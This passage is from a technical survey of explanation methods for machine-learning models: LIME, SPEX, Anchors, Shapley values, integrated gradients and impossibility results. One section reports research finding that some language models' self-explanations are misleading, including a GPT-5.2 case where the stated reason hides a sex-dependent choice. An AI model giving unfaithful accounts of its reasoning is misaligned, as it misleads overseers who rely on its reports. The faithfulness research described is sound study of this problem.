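If a fact appears in two sentences and either is enough for the answer, removing one sentence at a time has no effect, so both get a weight of zero. If each sentence is missing half the time, as in ContextCite, a regression without a penalty gives each sentence half the effect of removing both. With *m* copies, each gets 1/2^(*m*−1) of the effect of removing them all, the same fraction that Garreau and Mardaoui found for a shape spread over several patches. Five copies get a sixteenth each, which the Lasso may well reduce to zero, so a fact could disappear from the explanation because the document repeats it.

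Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest testing the surrogate on a few extra masks before trusting it. But with five copies of a fact, only one mask in 32 removes them all, so a small test would probably miss the problem. Methods that stay close to the original text do worse. C-LIME can't detect the fact if the document has more copies than it removes at once. In Focus-LIME, a copy that the proxy has filtered out stays in the text and hides the influence of the remaining copies.

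The opposite problem arises when an answer needs several components together. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods with one weight per word give "never" and "fails" positive weights, although neither word is positive by itself. SPEX fits a surrogate that also has coefficients for sets of components:

*g*(*z*) = Σ *F*(*S*) × (−1)^(number of components in *S* that the mask keeps)

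The sum runs over a short list of sets. For the pair "never" and "fails", the second factor is +1 if both words or neither are present and −1 if only one is. A positive coefficient therefore means that the words are favourable together but unfavourable when only one appears.

Finding the right sets is hard because 100 components contain about 75 million groups of five. SPEX assumes that only a few sets matter and chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, a technique from telecommunications for recovering a message from a noisy signal. It can then identify the important sets from the model's responses without searching through all of them. This works with up to about 1,000 components. On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, the surrogate matched the model's output on new masks up to 20% better than methods with one weight per component.

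In one case, the question required facts from three sentences in a text of 128, and the strongest three-way combination that SPEX found was exactly the three that human annotators had marked. Kang and colleagues also report that SPEX recovered more of the marked sentences than other interaction methods across the dataset. However, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotators marked a flat list of sentences, which doesn't show how they combine. The score doesn't test whether SPEX found the right combinations either, because it measures what share of each set the annotators had marked, and a "set" of one marked sentence gets the maximum score.

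SPEX can also help with debugging. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the five people on the track. The correct answer was not to pull the lever, and the model got it wrong 92% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative weights to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative combination of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. That reading is plausible, but rewording the question without those words would test it more directly.

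Combinations can also reveal redundancy. In a photograph of a dog with a basketball, SPEX found negative interactions between different parts of the dog, meaning they contributed less together than the sum of their separate effects. A linear surrogate loses this information when a document repeats a fact.

SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 components, compared with ContextCite's 32. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this about tenfold by assuming that important combinations contain smaller important ones. If an answer depends on three sentences, for instance, pairs of them and single sentences will usually have some effect too. ProxySPEX fits boosted decision trees, which build up combinations one component at a time, to the model's outputs and then extracts the strongest combinations from the trees. It matched the outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than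 the Lasso, which stopped improving as the number of calls grew.

Butler and colleagues measured this nesting directly in a sentiment classifier and a model that matches images with captions. In both, removing one element from an important combination left another important combination over 80% of the time. Neither model generates text, but ProxySPEX also did well on two question-answering datasets with Llama models, which is indirect evidence that nesting occurs in text generators too. In simulations where large combinations mattered without their parts, the trees did badly. The developers of both methods acknowledge that even a correct list of combinations is harder to read than a few highlighted sentences.

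### The model's own account

A language model can also generate an explanation of its answer, which requires only one call and no masks. The explanation may sound convincing whether or not it is true, so researchers test whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. A model might read a patient's description, predict whether the patient had heart disease and explain its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

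(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Over 7,000 pairs of cases, a model's own explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. They helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

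Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation was that it avoided actively intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, its answer was to swerve into the men. All the questions had two possible answers and most came from tables of personal or medical data, so the results may not apply to long written answers.

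Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared models' own explanations with MExGen highlights. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows how many more answers GPT-5 mini predicted exactly with each type of explanation.

| What the predictor saw | Gain (percentage points) |
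|---|---|
| Highest-ranked word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Highest-ranked sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Highest-ranked sentence and word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Model's explanation, written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning, written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Single highlighted words were useless for this purpose, but a highlighted sentence helped more than an explanation written afterwards. Adding a word to the sentence reduced the gain even though it removed no information, so the scores partly reflect how GPT-5 mini responds to the wording.

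Step-by-step reasoning helped much more than the other explanations, but much of its benefit was not specific to the model that produced it. Reasoning from the Llama model raised the accuracy of predictions about that model by 24 points and of predictions about the other two models by an average of 18 points. It probably helped because it contained information about the passage. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage did not mention the office in the next question.

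Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, they argue that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to a record of how it reached that answer. Their argument is hard to reconcile with the advantage over stronger outside models that Mayne and colleagues found, unless that advantage comes from something else.

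Their objection to existing tests of faithfulness is more persuasive. Many of these tests delete the words that an explanation names and check whether the answer changes. But a language model may answer differently when run twice on the same prompt, or when someone removes a comma. It may also keep its answer after all the relevant words are deleted, because it can answer from what it learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues grant that an unchanged answer can be evidence against an explanation that names those words. Variation between runs and sensitivity to small edits also affect ContextCite and similar methods, at least when they compare newly written answers. The test by Mayne and colleagues avoids artificial deletions by using real records, but they ran each model only once per case, so they may have counted some explanations as misleading because of chance variation in the answers.

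## Showing a few components: how selection works in the method and among people

A LIME explanation of a photograph with 100 patches usually shows the user ten of them and leaves out the other ninety. People also leave out nearly everything when they explain things to each other, but they choose what to keep differently.

### The limit on length

Ribeiro and colleagues set *K*, the limit on the number of components, to 10 for photographs and for most of their tests on text, and to 6 when volunteers had to choose between two classifiers. They suggest that *K* could be as large as the user can handle or could vary between inputs, but they kept it constant and left other values to future work. A fixed *K* does not adjust to the number of components the prediction depends on, so if sixty words matter, a list of ten leaves out fifty.

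The omitted weights may each be small but have a large total. Suppose ten patches have weights of 0.04 each and the other ninety have weights of 0.005 each. If the explanation highlights only the first ten, their weights sum to 0.40 and the omitted weights sum to 0.45, so the explanation leaves out more than half of the total weight.

For text, hiding words also distorts the weights of the displayed ones. After LIME chooses its ten words, it refits the surrogate without the others. Because words tend to be kept or removed together in the altered texts, each displayed word's new weight includes part of the hidden words' weight. In a long text, if all altered versions count equally, that part is 1/(*K* + 2) of the hidden words' total weight, or a twelfth for a list of ten. With the numbers above, a word whose weight in the full fit is 0.04 would appear with about 0.08. This distortion doesn't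 affect image patches when all masks count equally, because LIME removes each patch independently.

For images, Ribeiro and colleagues often show only the patches with positive weight, since these suggest why the model might predict the class. This hides any evidence against the prediction. If a dog's ears raise the probability of "husky" by 0.3 and its collar lowers it by 0.25, the user sees only the ears. The display also looks the same whether R-squared is 0.9 or 0.1, and it doesn't show when one patch matters only in combination with another.

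### How people choose causes

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) reviews research from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things. He concludes that people rarely, if ever, expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. They are good at picking one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number, and their choices follow certain patterns.

One of his examples is a story that the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky used in an experiment. A man called Mr Jones dies when a truck driven by a teenager on drugs hits his car. The story is a few paragraphs long, but a diagram of it contains over 20 events and 30 causes. Participants imagined being Mr Jones's relatives and completed a sentence beginning "if only". Those who had read that he took an unusual route home tended to change the route, and those who had read that he left early tended to change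 the time he left. When participants imagined being the truck driver's relatives, they more often changed something the driver had done.

People prefer explanations that cite abnormal causes. When someone asks why the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, "faulty seals" is a better answer than "oxygen in the atmosphere" because most shuttles don't have faulty seals, while oxygen is present at every launch. It is better even though the oxygen was certainly a cause and the seals only a likely one.

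A cause also has to be relevant to the listener. In another experiment that Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone after a school fight, and then explained the assault to a partner. They talked about the fight if the partner already knew about George's character, and about his character if the partner already knew about the fight. Irrelevant details can weaken the effect of relevant ones. People who learned how many hours a student named David spent studying made less extreme predictions of his grades if they also received irrelevant facts about him. This effect disappeared when the researchers told them that the facts had been picked at random. Padding a list of highlighted words to ten might similarly weaken the impression of the two that matter, though the experiment did not test highlights.

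Miller puts the most emphasis on contrast. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened *instead of* something else, even if they don't mention the alternative. A good answer gives a cause that is present in the actual case and has no counterpart in the alternative.

This leads Miller to separate causal attribution from causal explanation. By attribution he means identifying the causes of an event, not dividing a prediction into shares that add up, which the next section covers. Extracting a chain of causes and showing it to someone is attribution. That person may be able to work out an explanation from the chain, but Miller holds that nobody has *given* them one, and he thinks it unreasonable to expect a layperson to interpret the chain for most AI models. He adds that much explainable AI research deals with attribution, which is often the easiest part because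 the causes are well understood and accessible in the model.

That last remark suits a program with explicit rules better than a neural network, where even attribution is hard. But the distinction does apply to LIME, which goes beyond displaying everything by selecting what to show, but doesn't take into account what the user asked or already knows. A later section discusses whether LIME's weights identify causes at all.

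### The largest weight and the best answer

Miller's running example is an imaginary program that identifies arthropods. In his simplified table, a fly has six legs, no stinger, five eyes, compound eyes and two wings. Suppose the program gives each species one point per matching feature, a removed feature matches nothing, and the program has labelled a picture as a fly. Each of the five features adds one point to the fly's score, so LIME gives each a weight of 1.

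A user who wonders why the program didn't choose "beetle" needs only the number of eyes, because that is the only feature in the table that differs between a beetle, which has two, and a fly, which has five. If the user was thinking of a bee, the answer is the absence of a stinger and the number of wings. The number of legs has as large a weight as any other feature, but it is irrelevant to both questions because beetles and bees also have six.

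LIME could answer such questions with a small change. Because the weights add when models are combined, a user could explain the fly's score minus the beetle's. The four shared features would cancel, leaving the number of eyes. But Ribeiro and colleagues explain each class separately, so someone who wants to know why the network preferred "electric guitar" to "acoustic guitar" has to compare two pictures. Miller argues that giving two complete explanations loses the advantage of a contrastive question, which is that the listener needs only the difference. The harder problem is that users often don't state the alternative. Miller suggests a program could assume they mean the normal case, such as a typical patient without the disease.

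LIME doesn't account for what is normal either. If the flu patient's ID number had the eleventh-largest weight, a limit of ten would remove it from the list, although it would probably interest the doctor more than anything that remained. Mittelstadt and colleagues make the general point that explanation tools usually select features by statistical weight, although relevance also depends on the interests and expectations of the person asking.

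Recent studies suggest that copying human habits doesn't always improve explanations. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which covers software agents with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, shows that contrastive explanations are significantly shorter. But shorter explanations aren't necessarily more useful. The paper cites earlier work on autonomous vehicles where contrastive explanations did not improve people's understanding significantly more than ordinary "why" explanations, but did make them better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

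*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) found contrastive explanations less effective when time was short. Its participants liked explanations that highlighted specific features, such as annual income, especially if these matched their expectations. They were less likely to express this preference when the decision was medical. The preference for expected features conflicts with Miller's account, because it suggests that people may be curious about abnormal causes but prefer explanations without them. A developer who chose a display by its user ratings could therefore end up hiding an unexpected feature, such as the patient ID.

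### Filtering by what readers consider relevant

Miller knew of no study that had used people's habits of selection to choose among the causes of a model's output. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried something similar with film reviews. They trained a classifier on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it judged 85.2% of the test reviews correctly. LIME highlighted the ten words with the largest weights. A second, much simpler model then predicted which of these words a reader would find relevant to the review's sentiment, and the display greyed out the rest.

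In the first experiment, 118 people judged 20 reviews with the classifier's help. The classifier misclassified half of them because the researchers had deliberately included extra mistakes. One group had written down the important words in ten sample reviews, a second had agreed or disagreed with LIME's choices in those reviews, and a third saw unfiltered highlights. The filters did not significantly improve accuracy. People in the two filtered groups rated the AI as more useful and felt they understood it better, but found the work more mentally demanding. Writing down words produced a poor filter. Participants named only 11 different words on average, compared with 52 in the group that reacted to LIME's choices, and they concentrated on praise. Their filters often greyed out "best" and "like".

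The second experiment, with 161 new participants, used one filter based on the pooled judgments of the group that had reacted to LIME's choices. When each participant saw a random selection of reviews, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8%, and the share of wrong predictions that people accepted fell from 44.4% to 31.5%. On the original 20 reviews, the filter again brought no improvement. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the fixed set, because participants' mistakes were concentrated in two of its reviews. That explanation is plausible, but the positive result still comes from a single comparison of about 80 people.

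The filter probably helped by adding the readers' own knowledge of language. On reviews that the classifier got wrong, the filter raised the share of highlighted words that pointed to the correct answer from 35.9% to 43.5%, partly by greying out words such as "this" and "to" that, according to LIME, had influenced the classifier. Participants therefore felt that they understood the model better after the display had played down part of what the model was doing. The experiments did not test whether their understanding had improved.

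This kind of filter would be a mistake for someone looking for faults in a model, because it can hide the words that reveal them. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. A relevance filter would grey out "Posting", even though it appeared in 22% of the training documents and 99% of those were about atheism.

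Lai and colleagues recognise this and propose different filters for different purposes. Someone debugging a model should see the abnormal features, and a rejected loan applicant should see the ones they can change. They have not tested these other filters. They also acknowledge that selecting features can make an explanation less faithful to the model, which is one reason they greyed words out instead of removing them. Where faithfulness is critical, they suggest keeping the original explanation and adding highlights on top.

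### Rules that are sufficient for a prediction

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), published by LIME's inventors two years after the original article, takes another approach. It starts from a case where LIME misleads. In "This movie is not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight. A reader who applies this weight to a sentence containing "not good" will wrongly expect "not" to make the prediction more positive, because the explanation does not show where the weight stops being valid.

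An anchor is a short rule that is true of the input and almost always sufficient for the prediction. Here the rule is that if a text contains both "not" and "bad", the classifier predicts "positive". Two numbers describe a rule *A* for an input *x*:

precision(*A*) = P(*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *z* satisfies *A*)

coverage(*A*) = P(*z* satisfies *A*)

Here *z* is a randomly altered version of the input and *f* is the black-box model, which in this case returns a label. The method looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95. It starts with an empty rule, adds one condition at a time and keeps the ten most promising candidates at each step. To estimate a rule's precision, it holds the components in the rule fixed and varies the others until it has enough samples for a reliable estimate. Each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes,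 and *MAnchors* (2025) proposes reusing earlier rules to speed up the search.

Anchors are selective too. In the earlier three-word example, the anchor would be "food" alone. It is correct and easy to apply, but it leaves out the other combination that produces the same output, "about" together with "everything". LIME's weights give at least a hint of that combination.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested both methods on 26 students with some training in machine learning. The students saw explanations of a model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases, or answered "I don't know" if they weren't very confident. The models estimated people's income, predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, and answered questions about two pictures. The table shows the results after one explanation. "Correct" is the share of the students' predictions that were right, excluding "I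 don't know" answers.

| Task | Correct: no explanation | Correct: LIME | Correct: anchor | Cases predicted: LIME | Cases predicted: anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8% | 68.3% | 100% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Rearrest | 83.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| Picture 1 | 61.5% | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
| Picture 2 | 68.4% | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

With anchors, the students were nearly always right but made far fewer predictions. On the income task, they got about 43 of every 100 cases right and none wrong, while with LIME they got about 61 right and 28 wrong. Which method is better there depends on how serious a wrong prediction is. On the rearrest task, LIME was better after one explanation, because the students made more than twice as many predictions with the same accuracy. But accuracy on that task fell to 72.9% after a second LIME explanation, compared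 with 95.8% after a second anchor. The students also answered faster with anchors, and 21 of the 26 preferred them. On balance, the study supports the claim that a rule makes it clearer when an explanation applies.

Some predictions have no short sufficient rule. One man in the income data had a predicted 57% probability of earning over $50,000, and almost any change to his record altered the prediction. His anchor needed nine conditions, including his country, race, age range and occupation, so it hardly applied to anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a LIME explanation may be more informative in such cases.

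The precision of an anchor also depends on how the program alters the input. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) point out in *A Sea of Words* that the 2018 article describes replacing words with similar ones, whereas the released code by default replaces each word outside the rule with "UNK" half the time. They proved that a version of the method that checks every possible rule never lists a word the classifier ignores. But it can leave out a necessary word that occurs many times. If a classifier requires both "great" and "food", for example, a review might contain "great" once and "food" five times. When the rule holds only "great" fixed, all five copies of "food" disappear in one altered text out of 32. The precision is then about 0.97, which is high enough for the method to accept the rule without adding "food" to the explanation.

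### Surrogates as scientific models

Unlike a highlighted patch, an anchor comes with a statement of where it applies. This difference is central to the argument of Mittelstadt and colleagues, who regard surrogates as scientific models, comparable to Newtonian physics, and doubt that they should count as explanations for lay users. They describe a surrogate as a do-it-yourself kit that an expert can use to answer "what if" questions and look for contrasts, as long as the questions stay within the region where the surrogate is accurate.

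They borrow a classification from the philosopher Mary Hesse. Some properties of a scientific model match the thing it represents, some don't, and for others nobody knows yet. The surrogate for the three-word example has all three kinds. It correctly ranks "food" first, its prediction for the full text is too high, and whether "food" would have a similar weight in another text is unknown. A developer who has tested the surrogate can sort its properties this way, but a patient or loan applicant who sees only the highlighted word can't, and may take all of them as facts about the model being explained.

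Selection also gives power to whoever chooses what to show. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that an organisation could attribute a decision to an acceptable feature, such as a postcode, that stands in for a legally protected one. The person affected would then have a reasonable-sounding explanation and less reason to contest the decision.

Mittelstadt and colleagues object to giving people an approximation without telling them where it fails. They also want explanations to be selective, so pointing out that every usable explanation omits something doesn't answer their objection. Ribeiro and colleagues made that argument in 2016, and Miller's review supports it, since a person explaining Mr Jones's accident leaves out nearly all of the 30 causes.

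People may not be content with short explanations. Miller describes an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which users of a music recommender received explanations that varied in accuracy and completeness. They liked accurate but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification. The researchers concluded that completeness mattered more than accuracy, though they advised against overwhelming the user.

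Mittelstadt and colleagues say that the people affected should learn an approximation's limitations, how resilient it is, which domain it covers and why someone chose that domain. For LIME, this could mean reporting:

- how well the surrogate predicts the model's output on new altered inputs;
- what replaced the removed components, how much of the input was usually missing, and why the developer chose those settings;
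- how many components the display leaves out, and their total weight for and against the prediction;
- whether the same components come out on top in a second run or with another bandwidth.

Most of this needs few or no extra runs of the black-box model. A developer could make good use of all of it, but the doctor with one flu patient probably couldn't, and more numbers might only distract her from the symptoms. Mittelstadt and colleagues allow that technicians can rely on an approximation if its range of use is clearly defined and tested. A similar arrangement would be safest for the doctor. Someone else would test where the surrogate works, and the program would show no highlights when her patient falls outside that range.

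## Attributions that account for the whole prediction

The weights in a LIME explanation have no fixed total. In the three-word example, the model outputs 1 for the full text and 0 for the empty one, so the words together raise the output by 1. Their LIME weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 1.25. A user therefore can't read 0.75 as "food" accounting for three quarters of the prediction. Some other methods do divide the prediction into shares that always add up, a property known as completeness:

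*φ*₁ + *φ*₂ + *φ*₃ + … = *f*(*x*) − *f*₀

Here *φ*ⱼ is the share of component *j*, *f*(*x*) is the black-box model's output and *f*₀ is the baseline. The baseline may be the output for a reference input, such as an empty text, or the average output over a dataset. If a loan model gives an applicant a score of 0.7 and its average score is 0.5, the shares of the applicant's income, age and other features must add up to 0.2. Completeness constrains only this sum, so an attribution can satisfy it without fully accounting for the causes.

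### Shapley values

The most popular complete attributions are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in a 1953 article on game theory as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. In an explanation, the components are the players and the winnings are the difference between the prediction and the baseline.

The calculation starts with the empty text and puts the words back one at a time, crediting each word with the resulting change in the model's output. Because this change can depend on which words are already there, the calculation averages each word's credit over every possible order. For the three-word model, which outputs 1 if the text contains "food" or contains both "about" and "everything", the average covers six orders.

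| Order in which the words return | Credit for "food" | Credit for "about" | Credit for "everything" |
|---|---|---|---|
| food, about, everything | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| food, everything, about | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about, food, everything | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| everything, food, about | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about, everything, food | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| everything, about, food | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The averages sum to 1, as completeness requires. Every order begins with the empty text and ends with the full one, so the changes along the way add up to the whole difference.

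With many components, it is easier to group the orders by which components are already present when component *i* returns. If *S* is that set, *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only *S* is present and *n* is the number of components, then

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the set *S* comes before *i*. For "food", it is 1/3 when no other word is present, 1/6 when either "about" or "everything" is present alone, and 1/3 when both are. When all masks count equally, LIME weights each of these four cases by 1/4, so it gets 0.75 instead of 2/3. Game theorists call the equally weighted average the Banzhaf value, and *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) cites an earlier proof that an unconstrained regression with equal weights produces it.

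Completeness helps with two problems from earlier sections. If a detector needs all four patches that a shape covers, each patch gets a Shapley value of 1/4, compared with about 1/8 from LIME. If a document repeats a fact five times and any one copy is enough to produce the answer, each copy gets 1/5 of the effect instead of 1/16, so the repeated fact is less likely to disappear from the explanation.

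### A regression with another kernel

The formula requires the model's output for every subset of components, which is impossible for a photograph with 100 patches. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found that LIME's own regression can compute Shapley values if it uses a different kernel and no complexity penalty. They called the resulting method Kernel SHAP. For a mask that keeps *k* of *M* components, the kernel is

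*π*(*z*) = (*M* − 1) / [*C*(*M*, *k*) × *k* × (*M* − *k*)]

where *C*(*M*, *k*) is the number of masks that keep exactly *k* components.

Unlike LIME's kernel, Kernel SHAP's gives the most weight to masks that remove either very few or nearly all of the components. With ten components, a mask that removes one or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a mask that removes five has a weight of about 0.0014. Kernel SHAP is therefore not local in LIME's sense, because an almost empty text counts as much as an almost complete one.

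The denominator is zero for the full and empty masks, so both get infinite weight in the fit, and the surrogate has to match the model exactly on them. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) writes this as two constraints: the intercept must equal the model's output with everything missing, and the intercept plus all the feature weights must equal the output with everything present. The feature weights therefore sum to the difference between the two outputs.

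In the three-word example, the constraints set the intercept to 0 and the sum of the weights to 1. The other six masks all have the same kernel weight, 1/3. If "about" and "everything" each get a weight of *t*, then "food" gets 1 − 2*t*, and the squared errors over the six masks sum to 12*t*² − 4*t* + 1. This sum is smallest at *t* = 1/6, which gives the Shapley values in the table.

The constraint makes the surrogate fit worse overall, lowering R-squared over all eight masks from 0.73 to 0.64. For a text with only "about" and "everything", the model outputs 1, while LIME's surrogate predicts 0.50 and the Shapley surrogate predicts 0.33. The Shapley surrogate is exact for the text the user is asking about and for the empty text, but LIME's fits the texts in between better.

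A correct total also doesn't show that Kernel SHAP has tried enough masks. With 100 patches it has to sample masks, as LIME does, so the individual shares vary from run to run. The constraint makes them add up to the right total in every run, even if the program has tried far too few masks to distinguish the patches.

Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values on the grounds that no other additive attribution has all three of the following properties. The first is completeness, which they call local accuracy. The second is missingness, which means that a component absent from the original input gets a share of zero. The third is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a component contributes at least as much as before in every context, its share does not fall. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) reformulated some of their definitions and proved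 both this uniqueness result and the one about the kernel.

They add that methods not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy, consistency or both. When all masks count equally, LIME's limiting weights violate only local accuracy. These weights satisfy consistency because each is a plain average of a component's effects, so it can't fall if none of those effects falls. The case for Shapley values over these weights therefore depends on how much a user needs the shares to add up. Both methods rank "food" and "about" in the same order. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that the same regression gives Shapley values, Banzhaf values or the effect of removing a single component, depending on the kernel.

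### What the sum leaves open

In a complete attribution, the components' shares add up to the full difference between the prediction and the baseline. This is useful when a display shows only ten components, because one more number can give the total for the rest. But many different sets of shares have the same sum.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) note in *Causal Shapley Values* that the credits add up in every order, so any weighted average of the orders is complete too. If a program used only the order "about", "everything", "food", it would give "everything" the whole prediction and "food" nothing. Symmetry, the requirement that components with interchangeable effects get equal shares, rules this out. It is a convention about dividing credit, not a fact about the model, although it seems fair.

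The shares also don't show what kind of interaction they come from. Suppose one model outputs 1 only if a text contains all five words on a list, and another outputs 1 if it contains at least one of them. For a text with all five words, each word's Shapley value is 1/5 in both models. Deleting one word changes the first model's output to 0 but leaves the second's at 1, so a reader can't predict the effect of deleting a word from the shares alone. LIME's weights don't distinguish the models either, since each word gets 1/16 in both.

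For numerical features, two complete methods can split the same interaction differently. Integrated gradients, a close relative of LIME for smooth models, averages the gradient between a baseline *x*′ and the input *x*. The formula, as *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) gives it, is

IGⱼ = (*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ⱼ d*α*

where *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. These shares also sum to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′). Take a model that outputs *x*₁²*x*₂, and let both features go from 0 to 1. Neither feature has any effect while the other is at 0, so the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2. Integrated gradients gives 2/3 to the first feature and 1/3 to the second, because it also takes into account how the output grows between the end points.

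The choice can matter on real data. In *Aumann-SHAP*, Belahcen and Mussard (2026) explain the change in a model's score when a person's record changes, for example from a rejected loan application to an acceptable one. They break each feature's change into small steps and treat the steps as players. With one step per feature, this gives the usual equal split, and with many small steps it approaches integrated gradients. On a German credit dataset, the finer split changed the ranking of the features in 12.3% of cases. On heart disease data, it turned cholesterol's share of an interaction from positive to negative. Belahcen and Mussard call the equal split an error, but that is true only if the features change gradually and together. Words don't meet this condition, because a word is either in a text or not.

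Completeness doesn't determine the right baseline either. According to Lundberg and Lee, a feature's share in a linear model with independent features is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose a loan model adds 0.01 to the score for each year of age, and the applicant is 30. Her age gets a share of −0.15 if the bank compares her with its customers, whose average age is 45, but +0.05 if it compares her with recent applicants, whose average age is 25. Both attributions are complete and describe the model correctly, but a letter based on the first would say that her age counted against her.

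In medicine, people have tried to choose baselines that make clinical sense. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) argues for using a version of the patient's data without the disease instead of all zeros. With a perfect baseline of this kind, integrated gradients gives a non-zero share only to the diseased parts, because the formula multiplies each feature's share by the difference between its values in the input and the baseline. The construction of the healthy version therefore largely determines which parts are highlighted, and if the model relied on a healthy area of the scan, the attributions would not show it.

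SHAP also requires deciding what it means for a feature to be missing. Lundberg and Lee define *v*(*S*) as the model's average output given the known features, which takes correlations into account. That average is hard to estimate, so the usual software fills in the missing features from other records as if they were independent of the known ones. It may combine a height of 190 cm with the weight of a small child. As with grey patches, the model's output for such a record may have little to do with its output for real people. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they propose a checklist for reporting them.

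### Can a complete attribution predict what the model will do?

People often use attributions to draw conclusions about the model. If income has a positive share, an applicant might conclude that a slightly higher income would raise her score. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that such inferences can be no more reliable than guessing.

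They treat the user's conclusion as a hypothesis test. The two hypotheses might be that the score rises with income near the applicant's actual income and that it falls. The user chooses between them by applying some rule to the attribution. Sensitivity is the probability that the rule answers "rises" when the score does rise, and specificity is the probability that it answers "falls" when the score falls. Each is the lowest such probability across the models that fit the relevant hypothesis. A person who ignores the attribution and answers "rises" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Random guessing always gives a sensitivity and specificity that sum to 1, so a useful rule needs a higher sum.

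The theorem covers any method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity means that when two models are added together, each feature's attribution in the combined model is the sum of its attributions in the two models. For example, if a model adds a function of income to a function of age, income's attribution depends only on the income function.

It also requires a class of possible models flexible enough that a model can change far from the input while staying the same close to it, and a baseline that depends on some of those distant inputs. Neural networks easily meet the first condition. Under these conditions, sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1 for questions about the model's behaviour near the input, whatever rule the user applies.

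A model with one feature shows why. Suppose two models both output 0.6 for an income of $50,000. Near that income, the first model's output rises with income and the second's falls. We can choose their outputs at much higher and lower incomes so that each model's average output is 0.4. Completeness then requires income's share to be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in both. A user who sees 0.2 can't tell which model produced it. If her rule is to answer "rises" with probability *p*, its sensitivity is at most *p* and its specificity at most 1 − *p*. Adding the same function of age to both models doesn't help, because linearity keeps the income shares equal.

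This is partly due to completeness, which ties the share to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. That difference depends on how the model behaves far from this applicant. A share of 0.2 correctly describes how the applicant compares with the baseline, but it doesn't show what a small raise would do.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that SHAP is always useless. If the user knows that the model is linear, a positive share for an above-average income means that the score rises with income. Bilodeau and colleagues investigated how often the failure occurs in practice, using neural networks on eight datasets. The tasks included algorithmic recourse, which means finding out what a person could change to get a different decision, and identifying spurious features, which the model uses although it shouldn't. SHAP and integrated gradients often did little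 or no better than random guessing, so the failure is not confined to specially constructed models.

Their alternative is to state the task first and then query the model directly. To find out what a small raise would do, one can run the model on many records with slightly different incomes and compare the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for this approach and estimate that it takes about 20,000 evaluations. That is four times as many as LIME uses by default for a table, but still practical for a small model. Some questions need far fewer. A doctor who wants to know what the flu model would predict without "sneeze" in the record can delete the entry and run the model once.

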